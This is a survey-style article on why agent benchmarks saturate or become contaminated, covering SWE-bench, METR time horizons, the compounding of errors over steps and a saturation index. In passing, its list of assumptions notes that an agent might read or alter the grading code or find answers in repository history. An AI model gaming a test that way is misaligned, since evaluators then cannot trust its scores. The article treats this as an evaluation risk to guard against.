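# Benchmark saturation and contamination in long-horizon interactive agent evaluation

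## Agent tests, question sets and the claim that agent tests last longer

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers and developers use to compare AI models. Most early benchmarks for language models were static question sets, in which the model answers each question once and a program compares its answer with a stored one. More recently, researchers have also tested language models as agents, which act repeatedly through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and see the result of each action before choosing the next. A long-horizon task requires many dependent actions.

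Static question sets become less useful once the best models all score about the same, or once the questions and answers end up in the training data for new models. Several makers of agent benchmarks have argued that their tests will stay useful longer, because it is hard to get many steps right and a memorised answer helps little in software that responds to what the agent does.

### One question and one software task

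MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. One of them, reprinted in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The four options are appeal to ignorance, double negative, equivocation and burden of proof. The model returns a letter, and a program checks only whether that letter is A. Random guessing succeeds one time in four. Nwadike and colleagues picked this example to show how much a model can answer from recall, since a reader who has never met the term can hardly derive it from the question.

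The software task comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark made from real bug reports from 12 popular Python projects. A user of sympy, an algebra library, had reported that the function kernS crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1) because the code read a variable before giving it a value. The text of that report is the task. The agent also receives the library's code from before the bug was fixed. That code and the Python installation that runs it are the environment.

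A language model only produces text, so a separate program, called the scaffold, has to turn that text into commands, run them and return the output to the model. The scaffold also decides which parts of the agent's earlier work stay in the model's input once the record grows too long. Through the scaffold, the agent can search the library, reproduce the crash, edit a file and try again until it stops or uses up its budget, which may be a cap on steps, time, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) or money. The full record of actions, observations and final state is called the trajectory.

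SWE-bench then grades the agent's repair with tests that the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows the test for this bug, which checks that kernS returns the expression 2*x/(x-1) when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". Tests like this one fail before the bug is fixed and pass afterwards. A second group of tests passed before the repair and must still pass, which catches edits that fix the bug but break something else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes. Its repair can differ from the human programmer's, and the steps it took don't affect the grade.

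Jimenez and colleagues built such tasks mostly by machine. They started with 93,139 pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, and kept the 11,407 that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They separated the tests in each from the gold patch (the human repair), then ran the tests with and without the patch. They kept a task if the software installed and at least one test failed without the patch but passed with it. They also dropped tasks whose tests call a function introduced by the gold patch, because no agent could guess its name. This left 2,294 tasks. The average gold patch touches about 33 lines in a codebase of 438,000 lines, so finding the right place to make the change is a large part of the work.

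A test written for one human repair can still wrongly reject other repairs. OpenAI gives the example of a report that an option named "copy" had no effect in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording that the project's programmers settled in a discussion the agent never sees. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task, and removed every task in which even one reviewer found a serious fault. This rule, which OpenAI called probably overzealous, removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the remainder.

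An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. Jimenez and colleagues first tested models without an agent. A search program gave the model some files, the model had to write its repair in one response, and the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on an easier subset of these tasks, depending on the scaffold. The scaffold still affects the scores of stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games, in the organisers' own run. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for the same model with a scaffold that keeps notes and lets the agent build a simulation of each game in code.

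Runs with similar scores can differ greatly in cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists runs on 165 questions that an assistant answers by browsing and reading files. One model scored 58.2% for $73, while a different model in a different scaffold scored 57.6% for $1,686.

Agent tests differ from question sets because they involve interaction, but both may use a fixed list of tasks. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of benchmark design, gives the example of a benchmark with 50 fixed web-development tasks in which the agent revises its work after feedback from a browser. SWE-bench is also a fixed list that anyone can download, so OpenAI counts it as a static dataset.

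### Three ways to measure length

"Long" can refer to the number of steps the agent takes, to the time the run takes on the clock, or to the time a skilled person would need for the same work. AgencyBench, a benchmark by Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, gives a sense of the first two. It has 32 scenarios, each with up to five tasks that build on one another. In one of them the agent writes a board game and then adds features to it stage by stage, while a second model plays the user and points out which requirements are still unmet. Li and colleagues give headline averages of 90 tool calls, a million tokens and hours of running time per scenario. Their figures for single models vary widely:

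| Model | Rounds of tool use | Hours | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 105 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 64 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 37 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 21 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

GLM-4.6 took five times as many rounds as the Qwen model but finished in less than half the time. Steps and hours are poor substitutes for each other, and both depend on the agent as well as the task. The headline figure is also somewhat high. The mean across all nine models in the comparison is about 53 rounds and 0.8 hours, and a scenario contains a little over four tasks on average, so a single task takes roughly a dozen rounds. Li and colleagues put the average for SWE-bench Verified at 15.

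The time a skilled human needs for a task stays the same whichever agent runs it, but it is usually an estimate. OpenAI's reviewers judged that 196 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an engineer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. They assumed the engineer would be able to find the solution.

### Saturation and contamination

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. That level may be below 100%, and it does not depend on how well people score. If the top scores are indistinguishable but not near that level, the benchmark is stagnant. The best models may all be stuck at a low score, and the scores of a later generation may spread out again. Using an index of how close the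 top scores are, Akhtar and colleagues find saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks. They add that saturation can be good news, since on a valid benchmark it may mean that models have solved the task.

Saturation is a problem for anyone who has to decide whether a model is safe to release. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes such a case in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Most of its tests of autonomous work had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tooling. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "below 50%". METR agreed that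 the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it relied partly on outside evidence, including its own tests, and found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

Training contamination means that a benchmark's tasks, solutions or close variants were in a model's training data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish a mild form, in which a model trained on thousands of problems of the same type may complete a familiar pattern where the test was meant to require reasoning, from a severe form, in which the model has seen the test items themselves and may recall them. SWE-bench is exposed to both because its bugs and their fixes are public on GitHub, and OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen them.

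Run-time contamination occurs when the agent encounters the answer during the test. This can't happen with a multiple-choice question unless the model has tools, but an agent may have a web browser, a file system and the history of a code repository. The project copies that Jimenez and colleagues made for SWE-bench keep the complete history of the originals, which includes the later change that fixed the bug the agent is asked to fix, unless someone removes it.

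Both kinds of contamination raise scores. A company that mistakes the higher scores for skill may release a coding agent that does badly on its customers' code, and a safety team may prepare for an ability that the model lacks. Faulty grading can instead lower them. OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track its models' autonomy as part of its framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and it worried that unfair tests hid real ability. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the reviewed ones. Agent tests still inform such decisions. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported results on a series of cybersecurity tests and cited METR's external testing in support of its risk assessment.

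### The case for durability

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest argument that agent tests resist saturation and contamination. It has 466 questions that are conceptually simple but tedious to answer. One is how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, as listed on a government website. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly.

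Mialon and colleagues compare GAIA's questions to "proof of work", a computation that is laborious to perform and easy to check. Each answer requires a chain of steps, and there are too many possible chains to try blindly. By design, the answers also did not appear in plain text in the training data of the time, so a model should not be able to recite them. Faulty reasoning can still produce the right answer on a multiple-choice test but rarely could on GAIA, and an evaluator can read the trace to make sure. If the answers leak anyway, new questions are easy to write. Mialon and colleagues therefore conclude that a gain in accuracy on GAIA "reflects actual system progress".

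Jimenez and colleagues were similarly confident about software, which they called a "rich, sustainable, and challenging testbed". Their pipeline can turn newly fixed bugs into tasks with little human work, so evaluators can always test a model on bugs fixed after its training. They also compared how models did on bugs from before and after the start of 2023, and found little difference for most models, with GPT-4 the exception. They took this as a sign that models were unlikely to "cheat" by reproducing a newer version of the code. But with success rates below 5%, the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

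Other researchers favour games as tests. *BALROG* (2024) argues that procedurally generated worlds prevent leaks of the test set, and *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) describes competitive games as "resistant to saturation". In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says it moved from fixed puzzles to games because it believes leading models had trained on very large numbers of similar puzzles. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used the puzzles' own number code for colours without being given it. In the new games, the agent receives no instructions and has to discover the goal by acting.

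The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that interactive environments can test planning and recovery from mistakes directly, because the outcome depends on delayed consequences of the model's own actions. Li and colleagues go further, criticizing earlier agent benchmarks as too short to separate the best models, which implies that more steps would help distinguish them.

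Unlike some other benchmark builders, Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025), in *Factorio Learning Environment*, expect ordinary agent benchmarks to saturate much as question sets did, because a task that can be finished has a maximum score. To avoid this, they propose a factory-building game in which production can always grow.

### The six assumptions

Taken together, these arguments rest on six assumptions:

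1. Errors compound over steps, so difficulty lasts. Every dependent step is another chance to fail, and even a low rate of error per step should keep long tasks hard after short questions have become easy.
2. The ceiling reflects the tasks and not the grader. When scores level off, the failures that remain are work the agents could not do, and correct work has not fallen foul of a bad test or a capped score.
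3. An agent cannot simply replay a solution from its training in an environment that responds. A model that has read the repair for kernS would still have to find the right file, make the edit and deal with whatever the software prints.
4. Nothing within the agent's reach gives away the answer or the score. This covers web pages, stray files and repository history, and also the grading code, which an agent might read or alter.
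5. Evaluators can detect leaks. They may do so from the trajectory, as Mialon and colleagues propose, or by comparing older tasks with newer ones, as Jimenez and colleagues did.
6. Benchmark makers can renew tasks faster than models master them. The new tasks have to be as hard and as well checked as the old ones, or scores from different years will not be comparable.

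## How many steps make a task hard

The first assumption, that compounding errors keep long tasks hard, is based on a simple calculation. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error makes the whole task fail. The agent then completes the task with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks, and at 99.9% it completes 90%.

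A tenfold cut in the error rate therefore turns a task that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Raising the success rate on a 100-step task from 10% to 90% requires per-step accuracy to rise only from 97.7% to 99.9%, whereas on one-step questions accuracy itself must rise from 10% to 90%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). If per-step accuracy improves from 99% to 99.9%, the length of task that a model completes half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. The same improvement would raise the score on a question set by less than one percentage point, so short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

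Longer tasks require lower error rates, but raising the success rate from 10% to 90% doesn't take a larger proportional cut in errors. An agent has to reduce its per-step error rate from about 2.3% to 0.105% on a 100-step task, and from 0.23% to 0.0105% on a 1,000-step task. Both are cuts by a factor of about 22. A task with more steps therefore delays the start of the rise from 10% to 90%, but how long the rise takes depends on how quickly agents improve.

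### From steps to hours

Because the number of steps varies from agent to agent, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures task length by the time a skilled human would need. Ord assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time, however far it has already come. The agent then completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/H), where H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. H works like a radioactive half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Ord compared this curve with METR's results on 170 software and research tasks. Judged by eye, it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter.

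For a task that takes a human eight hours, Ord's formula gives an agent a 10% success rate when H is 2.4 hours and a 90% success rate when H is about 53 hours. H therefore has to grow by a factor of ln(0.1)/ln(0.9) = 21.9, or 4.45 doublings. This factor is the same for a task of any length because the length cancels out.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon, H, of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the climb in H takes 31 months. Growth has since been faster. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put it at about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling every three and a half months. If H doubles every 3.6 months, the climb takes 16 months.

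The agent takes 1.7 doublings to go from 10% to 50% and another 2.7 to reach 90%. Reaching 99% would take 3.4 more.

### Why METR's own curve gives a longer climb

METR fits a logistic curve to its results, with success equal to 1/(1 + (t/H)^β), where t is the length of the task and H is the length at which success is 50%. The slope β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. To raise success on a task from 10% to 90%, H has to grow by a factor of 81^(1/β), which is about 6.34/β doublings.

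METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, compared several ways of fitting the curve and found that a single slope shared by all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. With that slope, and after a correction for errors in the human times, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of an hour and a half. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.84. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted a separate slope to each of ten leading models, and these vary a good deal:

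| Curve | Doublings from 10% to 90% | Months, if H doubles every 3.6 | Months, if H doubles every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 4.45 | 16 | 31 |
| Logistic, steepest of Zhao's ten slopes | 6.3 | 23 | 44 |
| Logistic, METR's shared slope | 7.6 | 27 | 53 |
| Logistic, shallowest of Zhao's ten slopes | 10.5 | 38 | 73 |

Part of the gap comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which predicts more successes on tasks far beyond an agent's horizon and more failures on tasks well within it. Even with a β of 1, the curve needs 6.3 doublings. The rest comes from the shallow slopes, which METR attributes partly to very short tasks. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. A steep logistic curve makes such failures almost impossible, so fitting them flattens the whole curve.

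METR checked this by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The implied number of doublings fell from more than ten to about seven. A few failures on easy tasks may therefore account for about two years of the slowest forecast in the table.

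The upper end of any such curve is poorly known. METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers, too few to fit the top and the bottom separately, and METR considers horizons at 99% success impossible to estimate without many more and better tasks. The doubling time is better known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with other treatments of the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If it shifted every horizon by the same factor, it would change the date when models start to succeed at a task, but not how long their success rate then takes to rise.

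### Steps of unequal difficulty

Ord's formula assumes that each minute of human time a task takes adds the same risk of failure for the agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a counterexample. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes and, as expected, succeeded on average about half the time on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. But it always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results across runs on the rest.

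Success may fall steeply with length for each kind of task, but at different lengths, so the average across a mixture of tasks declines more gradually. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

It later became central to a disagreement about how the hazard changes during a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall over time. For every model, the best fit had the hazard falling, as if an agent that got through the first hour became less likely to fail in the second. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant hazard, and lower values mean a faster decline. The shape was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result and gave up the constant rate. With a shape of 0.6, success falls from 90% to 10% over 7.4 doublings of task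 length, close to the figure from METR's shared slope.

Zhao then proved that the fitted curves alone cannot show how the hazard changes within a task. Tasks with a constant or even rising hazard can produce the same curve if they differ enough in difficulty. Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information, because their outcomes match more often when tasks differ in difficulty. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no clear case of a falling hazard for any model. The data suggested a rising hazard for several leading models, but in METR's newer data that result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks with real human timings. These findings depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, including that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.

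If progress stretches the time scale of every task by the same factor, the success rate on a single task rises from 10% to 90% in about 2.3 doublings, on Zhao's median estimate for the leading models in the newer data. That takes 8 months at the faster pace and 16 at the slower. The average score over many tasks takes several times longer to rise that far, because agents master the tasks one after another. A benchmark of day-long tasks that are about equally hard for agents could therefore saturate faster than one that mixes easy and hard hour-long tasks.

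Task difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with the time humans need. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks vary freely with human time instead of assuming that each doubling adds the same amount. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and climbed steadily elsewhere. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A doubling time measured while models' horizons were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range may be too optimistic for longer tasks.

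### Errors that agents repair and errors that spread

Under the formula p^n, any single error also fails the task. But an agent can notice and fix an error, as a programmer usually does after breaking a test. An agent with 99% accuracy per step that repairs nine in ten of its errors completes 90% of 100-step tasks, the same share as an agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Changes to the scaffold can also help. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to an earlier state after an error, and reports higher success on long tasks with several models and scaffolds. The benefit depends on the environment, because some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

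People's success rates may fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would predict about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but also noted that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

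Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning and almost no knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far above the rate on the first turn, and accuracy on single turns dropped as the runs went on.

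To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate than at the start even when the record had no errors, so the length of the input explains part of the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect with an error-free record but got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

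Self-conditioning can lower the score only on tasks where an agent can recover from an error. If the first error ruins the task, the agent has no earlier mistakes to copy before it fails. Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning, at least in the simple task tested, so the effect is a weak reason to expect long tasks to stay hard.

In another experiment, the researchers gave each model many words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six words. Among models that reasoned first, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate was constant, Claude-4 Sonnet made about one error in 1,900 steps and GPT-5 about one in 9,800. Their per-step accuracies would then be 99.95% and 99.99%, a difference too small to measure with most question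 sets. Sinha and colleagues consider progress on this task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, since real steps vary in difficulty and an agent may have several correct plans to choose from.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of four lengths that were closer to ordinary agent work. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks and 22.2% of the long ones, which were about four times as long. If errors were independent, it would have completed about 33% of the long tasks (0.758^4). The paper attributes the difference to agents tending to stick with a wrong tool call or hypothesis once they have made it.

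The averages for all ten models suggest the opposite. Success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, but the chance of completing four independent short tasks in a row would be only 34%. Averaging over unequal models may explain some of that difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it. On the very long tasks, mean success was 52.1%, and the three most reliable models each completed at least 79%.

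Some failures also came too early for accumulated errors to explain them. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. The longer tasks may have been harder from the start.

Compounding helps explain why first scores on long tasks are low, but so does selection. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within one or two years. Compounding does not make the difficulty last. Under the constant-hazard formula, scores on a task ten times as long start to rise 3.3 doublings later (12 months at the faster pace, 23 at the slower), then go from 10% to 90% in the same time as on the shorter task. Whether the first assumption holds for a given benchmark depends on how fast agents become more reliable.

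## How saturation is measured and how quickly agent benchmarks reach it

SWE-bench Pro is a set of software tasks meant to be longer and more realistic than those in SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, leading models went from solving 23.3% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. This shows that agents improve quickly, but a high top score alone does not make a benchmark saturated, since the best models may still be far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only when its top scores are both indistinguishable and near the ceiling, and they propose a saturation index that anyone can compute from a leaderboard.

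### The saturation index

The index needs the number of tasks, n, and the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s1 and s5. It compares the gap between those scores with the gap's standard error, which is roughly how far the gap would move by chance if the benchmark had used a different sample of similar tasks. The calculation is:

- SE = √([s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)] / √n)
- R = (s1 − s5) / SE
- S = exp(−R²)

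S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call values below 0.3 low, values of 0.7 or more high, and values of 0.9 or more very high.

The first line uses √n where the textbook formula has n. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. The textbook formula would give the largest ones such small standard errors that they would rarely count as saturated, so the study uses the square root as an "effective" size.

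Using the effective size instead of the full task count can change a benchmark's rating from low saturation to very high. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best scores 77%. With an effective size of about 22 tasks, the standard error is 12.3 percentage points, R is 0.24 and S is 0.94, which is very high saturation. With all 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.6 points, R is 1.16 and S is 0.26, which is low. Scores can be this close in practice. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the ten best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard all lay between 76% and 80% in April 2026.

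Neither value is enough to tell whether such a benchmark can still rank the leading models. A significance test at the 95% level requires R above 1.96, or S below about 0.02. The three-point gap fails that test even with all 500 tasks counted, although S is rated "low" in that case. The gap would have to be about 5 points to pass, or about 24 points with the effective size. The index thus combines a very cautious noise estimate with lenient cut-offs, and S is best read as a measure of how crowded the top of a leaderboard is.

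The formula also treats the two scores as independent, but both models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so a gap between them is more reliable than the formula indicates. Dong and colleagues use a paired variant of the index, which uses the task-by-task differences between the models to measure noise.

When Akhtar and colleagues recomputed the index with the full n, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same band. Using the full n can only lower S, so fewer benchmarks would count as highly saturated. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing how crowded two benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated.

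Agent benchmarks are especially exposed to this problem because their tasks are expensive to build and run, so each benchmark has few. Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a command line, had 74 tasks in its third version. In the scores published at release, the best model solved 34.4% and the fifth-best 17.8%. Despite this wide spread, the index gives an S of 0.53, or moderate saturation, because it counts the 74 tasks as fewer than nine. If it counted all 74, S would be 0.004.

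### Sixty benchmarks

To find out which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring, up-to-date leaderboards and regular use, then added others to allow comparisons such as English with multilingual tests. The final set had 60 benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old, and they recorded 14 properties of each.

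Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high in 14. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. Taken alone, this trend with age is not statistically significant. When the researchers included all the benchmark properties in one regression, age and test set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

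The effect of test size comes partly from how the index is calculated. If the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 77%, increasing the test from 500 to 50,000 items lowers S from 0.94 to 0.55. A larger test measures small differences more precisely, but the finding does not mean that large tests are harder to master.

Age is difficult to interpret too. An older benchmark has had more time to leak into training data, developers have had more time to tune models to it, and more generations of better models have been tested on it. Akhtar and colleagues favour repeated optimisation against a fixed target as the explanation, but acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause from their data. Age is also correlated with other benchmark properties. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, and benchmarks with known faults were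 both more saturated and about 21 months older. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which makes expert writing the most promising design choice in the study, though the researchers caution that age still confounds this comparison.

The study found no detectable difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test data, or between multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The first result is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. With 29 of the 60 saturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time, so even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, the result would have narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold. The study therefore can't establish whether keeping test data private helps.

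Agent benchmarks make up an equally small part of the sample. The appendix lists SWE-bench, tau-bench (conversations in which an agent serves a simulated customer) and two versions of Terminal-Bench. The study has no hypothesis comparing agent benchmarks with question sets, and its five detailed cases are all question sets or collections of short problems. The text-only rule also excludes tests in which the agent operates a computer through its screen. The histories of individual benchmarks are therefore the place to check whether agent benchmarks take longer to saturate.

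### Plateaus below the ceiling

When the scores on a leaderboard are close together, the index does not show whether the benchmark is saturated or merely stagnant, because the formula uses the best score anyone has reached instead of the benchmark's ceiling. A group of models stuck at 40% can therefore get the same S as a group stuck at 95%. LiveBench, a question set that its makers update regularly, has an S of 0.99 with top scores of around 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnating. The count of 29 therefore includes benchmarks on which scores may still rise and spread out. In slides on the study, Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI, the fixed puzzles that came before the games of ARC-AGI-3, as an example of stagnation that a later advance resolved.

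SWE-bench Verified shows that scores can level off before agents reach a benchmark's limit. The ten best entries on its official leaderboard spanned 19.2 points in September 2024 and 3.6 points two years later, when Dong and colleagues could no longer separate any of them statistically. Scores had levelled off at about 80%, but the ten entries had together solved 91% of the tasks, so most of the tasks that one agent failed were solved by another. Outside the leaderboard, scores were much higher. R&D World (2026), drawing on Anthropic's own documents, lists 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026. How much of the rise from 80% to 95% reflects skill is uncertain, because the tasks are public and some of the tests are faulty.

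The evaluation company Vals AI stopped testing new models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 because the benchmark had saturated, according to its page *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026). The best score it listed in June was 73.2%. A month earlier, the benchmark's makers had released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, and their release notes reported a gain of about 12 points for one agent (Terminal-Bench, 2026). In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on the two versions and found that the order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958), so the faults had lowered scores without much effect on the ranking.

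The evidence for saturation is stronger on the repaired version. In October, the top three scores in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) were within two points of each other, at 87.6%, 87.3% and 85.8%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* notes that every task has been solved.

### How fast scores have risen

The table shows how long the best published score took to rise on several agent benchmarks and two well-known question sets. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and Humanity's Last Exam covers specialist knowledge and reasoning in many disciplines. The GPQA scores come from Akhtar and colleagues and from developers' figures collected by CodingFleet. The first score on Humanity's Last Exam comes from Phan and colleagues' paper of the same name (January 2025), and the latest score with tools comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2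 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

Percentage points understate progress near the top of the scale, where few failures are left. The last column therefore gives the average time the odds of success (the number of successes per failure) took to double. A rise from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, and so does a rise from 80% to 89%.

| Benchmark | Type | First score | Latest score | Months between | Months for the odds to double |
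|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Agent | 33.2% (Aug 2024) | 95.5% (June 2026) | 22 | 4.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Agent | 23.3% (2025) | 80.3% (2026) | 8 | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Agent | 20–30% (2025, in development) | 73.2% (June 2026) | 7 or more | 2 or more |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Agent | 83.4% (May 2026) | 87.6% (Oct 2026) | 5 | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Agent | 34.4% (July 2026) | 43.5% (summer 2026) | under 2 | too short to estimate |
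| GPQA Diamond | Questions | 38.8% (Nov 2023) | 94.5% (June 2026) | 31 | 6.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Questions | 8% (Jan 2025) | 59.0% (June 2026) | 17 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, tools in the later test | Questions | 8% (Jan 2025) | 74.2% (Nov 2026) | 22 | 4.4 |

In May 2025, just after Terminal-Bench was released, Claude Opus 4 held the record with 43.2%, the lowest score on that model's card, according to Terminal-Bench (2025), which added that other benchmarks were rapidly saturating. A month later another agent had beaten the record, and a post by Terminal-Bench discussed whether the benchmark would soon be saturated too. For version 2.0, released in November, the builders dropped easier tasks and aimed to keep leading models below 50%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Alex Shaw, one of the creators, later said in an interview with Snorkel AI that models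 had scored 20–30% while the team was building version 2.0 and were now at 75–80%.

Version 3.0 came out in July 2026 with new tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 83.8% of the tasks in version 2.1 and 33.8% in version 3.0, and its lead over Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. So the new tasks made the benchmark informative again for a while. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 43.5% for Claude Opus 5 on version 3.0.

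Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* dates Terminal-Bench 4.0 to August, a month after 3.0, but the changes were small for a new major version. The team removed eight of the 74 tasks, two of them because every model in the latest generation had solved them in all five attempts. It also fixed other tasks and gave agents a flat limit of eight hours per task. In September, the published results for version 4.0 included a score of 55.8%. The difference between that score and 43.5% does not measure progress, because the time limits were longer and the tasks had changed.

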